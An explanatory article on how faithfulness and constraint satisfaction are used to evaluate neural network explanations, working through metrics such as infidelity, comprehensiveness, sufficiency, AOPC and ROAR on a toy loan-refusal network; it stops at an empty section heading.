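# Faithfulness and constraint satisfaction as measures of neural network explanations

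## What do faithfulness and constraint satisfaction mean for an explanation?

An explanation of a neural network is an account of why the network gave a particular output or how it behaves across many inputs. People want explanations because a network stores what it has learnt in millions or even trillions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons. Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness and constraint satisfaction, among other measures. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the network's behaviour. Constraint satisfaction is how well an explanation, or something closely connected with it, agrees with knowledge expressed in a form that a computer can check. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

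### The network and the forms of explanation

For testing purposes, a trained network is a function that takes a list of features as input and returns a score for each possible answer. For example, a network that decides on loan applications might take the applicant's age, income, debt and years employed as features, and return one score for "refuse" and one for "approve". Its decision is the answer with the higher score.

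Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that someone explaining a refusal picks the score for "refuse" and keeps tracking that score while changing the application, even when the changed application would be approved. Most faithfulness tests measure how this score changes.

Explanations come in several forms. The examples below are invented and all concern the same refused applicant.

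| Form | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each feature's influence on one prediction | Debt +0.5, years employed +0.2, age 0, income −0.1 |
| Rationale | A set of features, without weights | Debt and years employed |
| Surrogate | A simpler model, such as a rule list or tree, that imitates the network | IF debt is over half of income AND years employed is under 2 THEN refuse |
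| Graph path | A chain of links between named things | Applicant → works for → firm → belongs to → shrinking industry |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have received a different prediction | The same application with a debt of $8,000 instead of $15,000 |
| Written reason | A statement in ordinary language | "Your debts are high for your income." |

A surrogate usually covers many applicants, while the other forms in the table each explain one decision. A program can easily convert some forms into others, for example by presenting the two features with the highest attributions as a rationale.

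Explanations of the same form can mean different things. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a reader can take a rationale to mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that these features are enough to support it. Suppose that a large debt is enough for a refusal, that a short work history is also enough, and that our applicant has both. Debt alone then supports the refusal, but the refusal doesn't depend on it, because the applicant would still be refused after clearing the debt. Whether "debt" is an accurate rationale therefore depends on which meaning the reader had in mind. Attributions are open to even more interpretations, since a reader can treat the numbers as predictions of how far the score will move, as a ranking, or only as a way of picking out the top few features.

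### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

The standard reference for the meaning of faithfulness is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to people. In their example, a system has an extra component, trained on justifications written by humans, that writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will probably convince people, but nothing in the component's training ties them to how the system reached its decisions.

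Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why faithfulness matters with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because its plausibility leads the judge to rely on it.

When a lender in the United States refuses a credit application, it must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which Shanklin and colleagues read as a legal demand for faithfulness. The law is partly meant to discourage discrimination, and a lender would defeat that purpose if it could cite a harmless reason when its network had relied on a protected characteristic.

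Faithfulness is also separate from the network's accuracy, because it compares the explanation with the network rather than the network's output with the world. If the loan network refuses a good customer because of a quirk in its training data, a faithful explanation points to the quirk, even though it is a bad reason to refuse a loan. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against scoring faithfulness with human-provided correct answers of any kind, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and such answers bias the score towards what the network should have done.

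Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and not need the explanation. Measuring whether an explanation helps people do their work fails too, which they show with an invented system. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though none of the highlights faithfully describe what drove the answer.

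Human judgement is still useful for measuring plausibility, and reference answers exist for some kinds of explanation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark whose annotators highlighted the part of each text that justified their decision, so a program can compute how much a network's highlights overlap with theirs. The survey adds that written explanations have no such reference answers.

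### Why there is usually no answer key

Testing a network's predictions is simple because each test input comes with a label. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, observe that explanations generally have no such labels. To write the correct explanation of a refusal, somebody would already have to know how the network reached it. Without correct explanations, nobody can confirm that a metric of explanation quality measures what its designers intended. At best, researchers can check whether the metric behaves consistently.

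Researchers can build artificial data in which the right answer depends on a known feature, and count an explanation as correct when it identifies that feature. But the designer only knows what determines the label, and the network may have learnt to use something else. Hedström and colleagues conclude that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true reference explanations.

What remains is indirect evidence, and every kind of it needs an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests in use when they wrote:

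- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. The same assumption justifies fidelity, the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the network's own output.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that change sharply between near-identical cases then count against a method.
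- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. This licenses the common test of deleting the supposedly important features and watching the score.

All three assumptions are open to doubt, and Jacovi and Goldberg expressly decline to endorse the last. In the loan network, for example, the effect of $15,000 of debt depends on whether the applicant's income is $20,000 or $200,000, so debt and income do not contribute independently. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

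Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's "reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour. Behaviour is the safer word for most tests in this field, because they use only inputs and scores. If two networks gave identical scores on every possible input, these tests would rate the same explanation equally for both, even if the networks computed those scores differently.

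Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the network, so it loses information and will disagree with the network on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove that methods are not faithful. They want researchers to assess instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

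### Constraints and what they apply to

Constraint satisfaction compares an explanation with a knowledge base, which is a written, machine-readable store of facts and rules. According to *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, a knowledge base may hold rules, ontologies (formal vocabularies of kinds of things and their relations), knowledge graphs (facts stored as links between named things) and constraints.

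A constraint is a statement that every admissible case must obey. For example, a person's years employed cannot exceed their age. A program can check this with two numbers. An applicant aged 35 with 12 years employed passes, and one aged 24 with 30 years employed fails. The violation rate is the share of checked items that fail, and it means little unless the reader knows what the items were. They can be of three kinds, and the same rule can apply to all three.

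Constraints can apply to a network's output. Suppose a different network reads scanned application forms and fills in the fields. If it returns an age of 24 and 30 years employed, the output itself breaks the rule, regardless of any explanation. Much of the work in the review by Stan and colleagues applies constraints to outputs, often by adding a penalty during training for each breach. Such penalties make breaches rarer, but only hard enforcement, for instance through the network's architecture, can guarantee that none occur.

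The loan network refuses an applicant aged 35, and a program offers the counterfactual explanation that the network would have approved the applicant with 36 years of employment. This may be correct about the network, which may well approve that input, but no 35-year-old can have worked for 36 years. Cases like this are common. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) checked counterfactuals from DiCE, a standard generating method, against rules such as "nobody under 17 holds a doctorate". Across four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of the counterfactuals broke at least one rule.

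Some constraints limit how the original input can change. *FCx* (2026), which presents an algorithm for finding feasible counterfactuals, requires that age never go down and that a higher level of education come with a higher age. Changing a 35-year-old applicant's age to 28 would break the first rule, even though 28 is an ordinary age for an applicant. Which constraints apply also depends on the form of the explanation. A list of attributions doesn't describe a person, so the rule about years employed cannot apply to it. A checker would need a rule about influence instead, for example that a higher income must never count towards refusal.

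To find out how much age matters, a program may perturb the input, changing the age to see how the network's score responds. For example, it might take an applicant aged 58 with 30 years of employment and replace the age with another applicant's, 24. The network then scores a 24-year-old who has worked for 30 years, and that score is used to judge the explanation, even though any fault here lies in the test. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) proposes excluding such entities from the computation, and gives the example of people who are both married and under five. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) would also use such rules to restrict changed inputs, and notes that the restriction may affect Shapley scores, which attribute a prediction to features by averaging over many combinations of them.

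Stan and colleagues warn that written knowledge can itself be wrong or incomplete. The rule about years employed is safe, but a worked example by Asael and colleagues includes a less safe rule, that no Manhattan property has more than four bedrooms. This rule holds for the four sample records beside it, but some Manhattan homes do have more than four bedrooms, and a check against the rule would reject a realistic counterfactual about one of them.

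### Why the two measures belong together

The case for treating faithfulness and constraint satisfaction together comes largely from the state of the literature. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 peer-reviewed studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep learning with symbolic structures such as rules, trees, logic or knowledge graphs. They found 262 of the studies through a database search that began with about 50,000 records, and experts added the other 11 during peer review. In 79 studies the researchers extracted a symbolic structure from a network after training, in 71 they injected knowledge during training, and in 123 they built symbolic reasoning into the network itself.

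The reviewers found that evaluation practice varied widely and that few studies involved human subjects. They also found that work on extraction emphasises faithfulness, while work on injection most often aims at constraint satisfaction and robustness. Each group thus tends to measure what its own method is designed to achieve and can miss problems that the other group's measures would detect. Extracted rules may imitate the network closely and still describe applicants who could not exist. A network with a low violation rate may decide on grounds that nobody has examined. The review lists this limitation for training with logical penalties, which certifies compliance without revealing the network's internal mechanism.

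The review's first recommendation is to report faithfulness and constraint satisfaction alongside accuracy. The others are to state exactly what symbolic knowledge a study assumes and how it is used in training, to include user studies or protocols for auditors where the stakes are high, and to develop benchmarks that pair each task with a machine-readable knowledge base. The review covers only symbolic methods, so it has little on feature attributions, for which researchers have proposed many competing measures of faithfulness.

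## How is the faithfulness of feature attributions computed?

To compute almost all metrics for feature attributions, a program changes the input, records how the network's score responds, and compares the response with what a reader would expect from the attribution. The metrics differ in which features the program changes and in what counts as a good result. Both differences appear even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

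Imagine a loan network with three yes-or-no features. Feature 1 equals 1 if the applicant has a large debt, feature 2 equals 1 if the applicant has a short work history, and feature 3 equals 1 if the applicant rents a home. The network's score for "refuse" is

s = 0.1 + 0.8·max(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3

where max(x1, x2) is the larger of the first two values. A large debt adds 0.8 to the score, a short work history also adds 0.8, and the two together add no more than either alone. Our applicant has all three features, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 1.0. To remove a feature, the program sets it to 0.

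| Features equal to 1 | Score for "refuse" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Only feature 3 | 0.2 |
| Feature 1, feature 2 or both, without feature 3 | 0.9 |
| Feature 1, feature 2 or both, with feature 3 | 1.0 |

The baseline here is 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, such as the population mean, values drawn from the training data, or a blurred copy of an image. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which surveys these metrics, stresses that the baseline significantly affects the result. For our three features, 0 has a plain meaning. It would be a more awkward baseline for income, because an income of 0 describes an applicant who earns nothing, which is different from ignoring income.

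Two standard methods give this applicant's features quite different attributions. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the score. Removing either the debt or the short work history changes nothing, because the other still adds 0.8, so the occlusion attribution is (0, 0, 0.1). The Shapley method starts from an empty application, adds the features in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Whichever of features 1 and 2 is added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.4 on average, and the Shapley attribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1).

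### Predicting how far the score will move

The most literal way to read an attribution is as a set of predictions about the score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test this reading with a measure they call infidelity:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here x is the input, φ is the attribution, and I is the change that the program subtracts from the input. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by its change and adds up the results to give the predicted drop in the score. The square brackets hold the actual drop. E is the average over the changes the tester has chosen. A lower value is better, and 0 means that every prediction was exact.

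If the tester removes one feature at a time, the score drops by 0, 0 and 0.1. These drops match the occlusion attribution, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley attribution is wrong by 0.4 for each of the first two features, so its infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0) / 3, or about 0.107. If the tester instead removes all three features at once, the score drops by 0.9. The Shapley values add up to 0.9, so their infidelity is 0, while the occlusion values add up to only 0.1, so their infidelity is 0.64. Readers therefore need to know which changes the tester made to interpret an infidelity score.

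Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution gets the lowest possible infidelity for several kinds of change, and the answers turn out to be familiar methods:

- For removing single features, occlusion is the best.
- For ever smaller changes to single features, it is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature.
- For moving the whole input to a baseline, it is any attribution whose numbers add up to the total change in the score.
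- For removing random subsets with a particular weighting, it is the Shapley value.

The tester's choice of changes to the input partly determines which method scores best, so it should depend on which changes matter for the use in question. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches rather than scattered random pixels, because the pixels around each scattered one preserve most of the information.

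Sometimes no attribution can fit all the relevant changes well. Removing either the debt or the work history alone leaves our score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. The two attributions can't each be 0 and also add up to 0.8. Infidelity adds up the attributions, so it assumes that features contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse.

The formula multiplies the attribution by the size of the change, so the attribution has to be the effect per unit of the feature. For a debt in dollars, this is the change in the score per dollar. Many methods instead report the feature's total contribution, which the tester first has to convert to a per-unit effect. In our example, every removal is a change of exactly 1, so the two are equal.

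Faithfulness correlation is less demanding. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, require only that the drop in the score be proportional to the attributions of the removed features. The program draws random subsets S of one fixed size and computes

faithfulness correlation = Corr(sum of φ over S, s(x) − s(x without S))

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Multiplying every attribution by ten would make the infidelity score much worse but leave the correlation unchanged, so correlation suits readers who care about the relative influence of features.

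The size of the subsets matters as much here as the kind of change did for infidelity. With subsets of one feature, the occlusion attribution has a correlation of 1 and the Shapley attribution has a correlation of −1, because its larger values go to the two features whose individual removal changes nothing. With subsets of two features, the drops are 0.8 for features 1 and 2 together and 0.1 for each of the other pairs. The Shapley sums are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the occlusion sums are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the Shapley attribution has a correlation of 1 and the occlusion attribution −1. Real networks with many features will rarely produce such a clean reversal, but readers still need to know the subset size to interpret this metric.

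### Removing a rationale or keeping nothing else

A rationale has no weights, so a tester can't use it to predict the size of a change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two metrics that need only a set of features. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. In this setting the features are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the score is the probability of the answer that the network originally gave. For a rationale R, the metrics are

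comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction score falls when the rationale is removed. A large drop suggests that the prediction depends on the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the rationale is kept. Lower is better here, because a small drop suggests that the rationale is enough to support the prediction. The name can be confusing, since a sufficient rationale has a *low* sufficiency score.

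Either metric can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the features that supposedly explain an answer makes the network more confident in it, a result DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Sufficiency is negative when the network is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, which can happen when the rest of the text contains evidence for another answer.

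For our applicant, the two metrics give these results:

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| {3} | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| {1, 2} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

{3} does better than {1} on comprehensiveness (0.1 against 0, higher is better), but {1} does better on sufficiency (0.1 against 0.8, lower is better). Features 1 and 2 are redundant, so the model's score stays high as long as either is present. {1} therefore does well on sufficiency but scores 0 on comprehensiveness, because feature 2 remains when feature 1 is removed. Renting a home is a minor factor in the refusal, but no other feature can replace its effect, so {3} does better on comprehensiveness.

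Each metric correctly tests one of the two meanings a reader can give to a rationale. For this applicant, the rationale {1, 2} scores well on both metrics, but a tester who compares only single features will miss it.

A rationale that names every feature, as in the last row of the table, gets the best possible sufficiency score here and the highest comprehensiveness, but it explains nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length. To turn an attribution into a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens, equal to the average length of the human rationales for that dataset. They also average each metric over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

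The scores depend heavily on the network and the dataset, so DeYoung and colleagues also report them for randomly ranked tokens. On film reviews, LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the input, beat random rankings on both metrics, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330 (lower sufficiency is better). On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the result for the network's attention weights (the weights it uses when combining information from different words) depended on the metric. They did slightly better than random rankings on comprehensiveness, with 0.105 against 0.081, but worse on sufficiency, with 0.583 against 0.487.

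Redundancy is only one way to produce such reversals. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a network with four features and three attributions for it, each of which does best on a different one of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The network's score never falls when a feature is added, so the measures can disagree even when the network doesn't behave oddly.

### Removing or restoring features in order

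Deletion curves use more of an attribution's ranking than a single cut-off, which ignores most of it. The program removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, then the top three, and records the network's score each time. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall early.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed this test for heatmaps, which display an image attribution as colours. They ranked regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them one after another with random values. They summarise the curve by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

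AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum, for k = 0 to L, of [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)]

L is the number of removal steps. A higher AOPC is better, and the published score is averaged over many images. The formula resembles comprehensiveness averaged over several lengths, and DeYoung and colleagues borrowed the name AOPC for their own averages.

In our example, the Shapley attribution ranks the features 1, 2, 3 (breaking the tie by feature number), and the occlusion attribution ranks them 3, 1, 2.

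| Ranking | Nothing removed | Top one removed | Top two removed | All removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

The Shapley ranking scores higher because it removes both redundant features by the second step. If the tester stopped after one step, the occlusion ranking would score higher, 0.05 to 0. Longer curves give some protection against redundancy, provided the redundant features are ranked close together.

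Some researchers report the area under the same curve, with a lower area indicating a more faithful ranking. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, use a version called selectivity, which ranges from 0 to 1. The software they used, Quantus, implements selectivity for images, so they converted each row of their tables into an image-like format in which each feature serves as a pixel.

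Insertion reverses the procedure, starting from a baseline, typically a blurred copy of the image, and restoring the top-ranked features first. A faithful ranking should restore the score quickly, so a larger area under the curve (AUC) is better. From a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the Shapley ranking gives scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.725. The occlusion ranking gives 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.575. The first insertion step tests whether the top feature is enough by itself, so redundancy does not hurt the Shapley ranking here. In this respect, insertion corresponds to sufficiency and deletion to comprehensiveness.

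Samek and colleagues obtain similar information by removing the *least* relevant features first, so the score should stay high for as long as possible. With the same baseline, this produces the same inputs as insertion, but in reverse order. For example, removing the least relevant of three features leaves the same input as inserting the top two. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) accordingly treats the two removal orders as convertible into deletion and insertion.

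Samek and colleagues also combine both orders into one number, the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. A large positive gap suggests that the ranking is faithful. The Shapley ranking scores 0.15 and the occlusion ranking scores −0.15.

### Adding noise instead of removing features

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) use random noise in place of removal. For the top k features of an attribution, the formulas that Shanklin and colleagues analyse are

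PGI = E|s(x) − s(x with noise on the top k features)|

PGU = E|s(x) − s(x with noise on all the other features)|

A higher PGI is better because noise on influential features should change the prediction, while a lower PGU is better because noise on the other features should not. Testers usually vary k and report the area under the resulting curve.

The vertical bars mark an absolute value, so a rise in the score increases PGI as much as an equal fall. Removing a feature that counts against the prediction therefore raises PGI but lowers comprehensiveness. For example, if a good income lowers the refusal score, removing it raises that score. PGI is thus better suited to attributions that rank features by the size of their influence in either direction, while comprehensiveness is better suited to those that rank features by their support for the prediction.

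Using noise instead of removal can also change which explanation scores higher. Suppose the three features could take any value, and the noise raises or lowers a feature by 0.5 with equal probability. (The score may then exceed 1 and cannot be a probability, but the arithmetic still works.) Raising feature 1 to 1.5 raises the score by 0.4, and lowering it to 0.5 has no effect because feature 2 is still 1, so the PGI of {1} is 0.2. The same noise on feature 3 moves the score by 0.05 in either direction, so the PGI of {3} is 0.05. This reverses the ranking under removal, where {3} scored higher than {1}. The reversal comes only from the change in perturbation, since the network and the rationales are the same in both tests, and PGI and comprehensiveness both concern whether the prediction depends on the named features.

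### ROAR: removing features and retraining the network

Every metric so far shows the network inputs that it may never have met in training, such as a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out. A falling score could mean that the removed pixels were important, or only that the network handles strange images badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with a procedure called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

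1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A greater loss of accuracy is evidence that the attribution method is more faithful. Because the new network was trained on images with greyed-out pixels, the unfamiliarity of those pixels should no longer cause errors, and a loss of accuracy should reflect the removal of information.

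Hooker and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible ranking. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until the useless features were gone and they began removing informative ones.

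They then ran ROAR on three image collections, ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for every condition. As controls, they used a random ranking and one from a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither depends on the network, so an attribution method that reveals something about the network should outperform both.

As a control, the researchers removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images. Without retraining, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the modified images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, which is good evidence against reading a raw deletion curve as a measure of lost information.

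Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, all popular attribution methods at the time, were no better than the random ranking and often worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several noisy copies of an image, didn't help either. Two relatives of SmoothGrad clearly beat the controls: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

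This result was influential, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attribution describes. Suppose, in a variation on our example, that a network uses only feature 1 and ignores feature 2, but that the two features are always equal in the data. An attribution that names feature 1 is right, and deleting feature 1 lowers the original network's score. But ROAR shows no loss of accuracy, because the retrained network learns to use feature 2 instead. Hooker and colleagues reply that measuring at many removal levels should expose redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed. This may reveal redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original network used.

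Song, Cha and Seo (2023) extended the objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by showing that an attribution can get a better ROAR result while containing less information about the network. In their proof, an input consists of two independent coin flips and the correct label is the first flip. The original attribution selects one of the two flips, depending on the network and the method. A fixed attribution that always selects the first flip contains no information about any network, yet it does better on ROAR because removing the first flip always removes the label, so the retrained network can only guess.

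Their experiments suggest that something similar happens with real images. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they compared two ways of removing half of each image at random. A retrained network reached about 71% accuracy when scattered pixels were removed, but about 28% when a single rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither method uses the network to choose what to remove, so the shape of the removed area must account for the difference. A rectangle can cover the whole bird, whereas scattered missing pixels can be inferred from their neighbours.

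Song and colleagues then blurred attributions from several methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet one type of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and another did so in 74. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions, had the same weakness, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons.

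These findings also cast some doubt on the original winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Part of the winners' advantage may therefore have come from the shape of what they removed, though neither paper measures how much. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting how blurry each attribution is alongside its ROAR result. They also caution that their evidence comes mainly from images, where neighbouring features are unusually similar.

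## Why do faithfulness metrics rank the same explanations differently?

Faithfulness metrics can rank the same attributions in opposite orders, even when each is computed correctly, mainly because they test different claims. Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the change in the model's score when the input is perturbed. Comprehensiveness uses the attribution only to select features, and measures how much the prediction depends on them. An attribution can pick out the right features and still mispredict how much the score will change.

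### Three choices behind a metric

Shanklin and colleagues take eight metrics apart to find where they differ. They describe each one by its faithfulness specification, which has three parts:

- The comparisons are the changed inputs that the tester sets beside the original, and the weight each one gets.
- The assessment rule determines which response from the network counts in the explanation's favour.
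- The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number.

In symbols, with the notation slightly simplified,

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation rule. For infidelity, ν is the tester's distribution of changes to the input, ℓ is the negative squared difference between the predicted and actual drops in the score, so that higher is better, and A is the mean.

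The scheme sets conditions to keep its three parts separate. The tester may not consult the network's score again when choosing comparisons, and the assessment may use only the scores of the original and changed inputs. A better assessment on one comparison must never lower the total. Shanklin and colleagues also require each translated metric to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original metric does. They leave out ROAR because it involves training a new network.

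The eight metrics fall into three families:

| Family | Metric | Changed inputs | Response that counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Any changes the tester chooses | A drop close to the predicted one |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets removed, all of one size | Larger drops where the attributions add up to more |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | A large drop |
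| Dependence | AOPC | Top-ranked features removed, at several lengths | A large drop |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise on the top-ranked features | A large change in either direction |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A small drop |
| Retained support | Insertion AUC | Top-ranked features restored to a baseline | A high score |
| Retained support | PGU | Noise on all the other features | A small change in either direction |

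Faithfulness correlation aggregates with a correlation, and the other seven metrics in the table use a mean. Some of the metrics are similar. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, have the same assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons.

Metrics from different families can disagree sharply. In a four-feature network that Shanklin and colleagues constructed, the score starts at 20, and removing each feature alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) therefore has an infidelity of 0 when the tester removes single features. But its top two features do worse than the other two on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping only the top two leaves a score of 1, while keeping only the other two leaves 6. Removing the top two lowers the score by 14, compared with 19 for the other two.

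### How infidelity reverses its own ranking

Even a single metric can rank the same explanations differently when its settings change. In the three-feature loan network, removing two features at a time instead of one reverses the infidelity ranking of the Shapley attribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and the occlusion attribution (0, 0, 0.1).

| Features removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by Shapley | Drop predicted by occlusion |
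|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Removing single features gives an infidelity of 0.107 for Shapley and 0 for occlusion, as calculated earlier. Removing pairs gives 0.107 for Shapley and 0.213 for occlusion, so Shapley looks more faithful. If the tester removes single features and pairs equally often, the two attributions tie.

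Yeh and colleagues explain that removing small subsets of features tests whether an attribution captures the importance of individual features, while removing large subsets tests whether it captures their combined importance. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the applicant fixed one problem should test single removals, but predicting the effect of both paying off the debt and staying longer in a job requires removing pairs of features.

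The aggregation rule can also reverse the ranking. For pairs, the squared errors are 0, 0.16 and 0.16 for Shapley, and 0.64, 0 and 0 for occlusion. If the tester reports the median instead of the mean, occlusion ranks first again, with an error of 0 against 0.16 for Shapley. Occlusion is exactly right about two of the three pairs and badly wrong about the third. Whether that is better than being moderately wrong about two, as Shapley is, depends on how much harm one large error would do.

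### Measurement error or an incomplete requirement?

One response to such reversals is to treat them as measurement error. On this view, each explanation has one true degree of faithfulness, the metrics estimate it with varying success, and researchers should look for the most reliable metric. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

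Measurement error does occur, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tester wants the infidelity over all pairs but samples only two and misses the pair of features 1 and 2. The estimates are then 0.16 for Shapley and 0 for occlusion, which is the wrong order. Sampling more pairs would correct this. It would not remove the disagreement between single features and pairs, because the figures in the table already cover every possible removal of each size, which makes both rankings exact.

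Shanklin and colleagues make the same argument about the eight metrics in general. Their translations recover each metric exactly, so the remaining differences come from the metrics' definitions, not from how well they are computed. If measurement error were the cause, the metrics would share one intended set of comparisons and differ only in how they approximated it.

They conclude that faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the network, but nobody can check that accuracy until they know what the explanation claims. Someone has to choose how to read a rationale or an attribution, which inputs the claim covers, and how strictly it must hold. These choices depend on what the explanation is for.

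A third possibility is that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness or privacy. One researcher might think that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's internal computation, while another might care only about how the network's score responds to changes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics don't reflect rival concepts, because all of them judge an explanation by the network's scores. This argument is weaker than the one about measurement error, because their scheme only admits metrics that rely on those scores and so would have excluded a metric based on a rival concept from the start. They restrict their conclusion to metrics for attributions and rationales, and they accept that some choices, such as the baseline, may be part of the specification in one setting and a source of measurement error in another.

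Testers can reduce measurement error with more samples or a better approximation. When metrics disagree because they are specified to test different claims, extra computation won't resolve the disagreement, and testers need a reason to prefer one claim over another.

### Baselines and unfamiliar inputs

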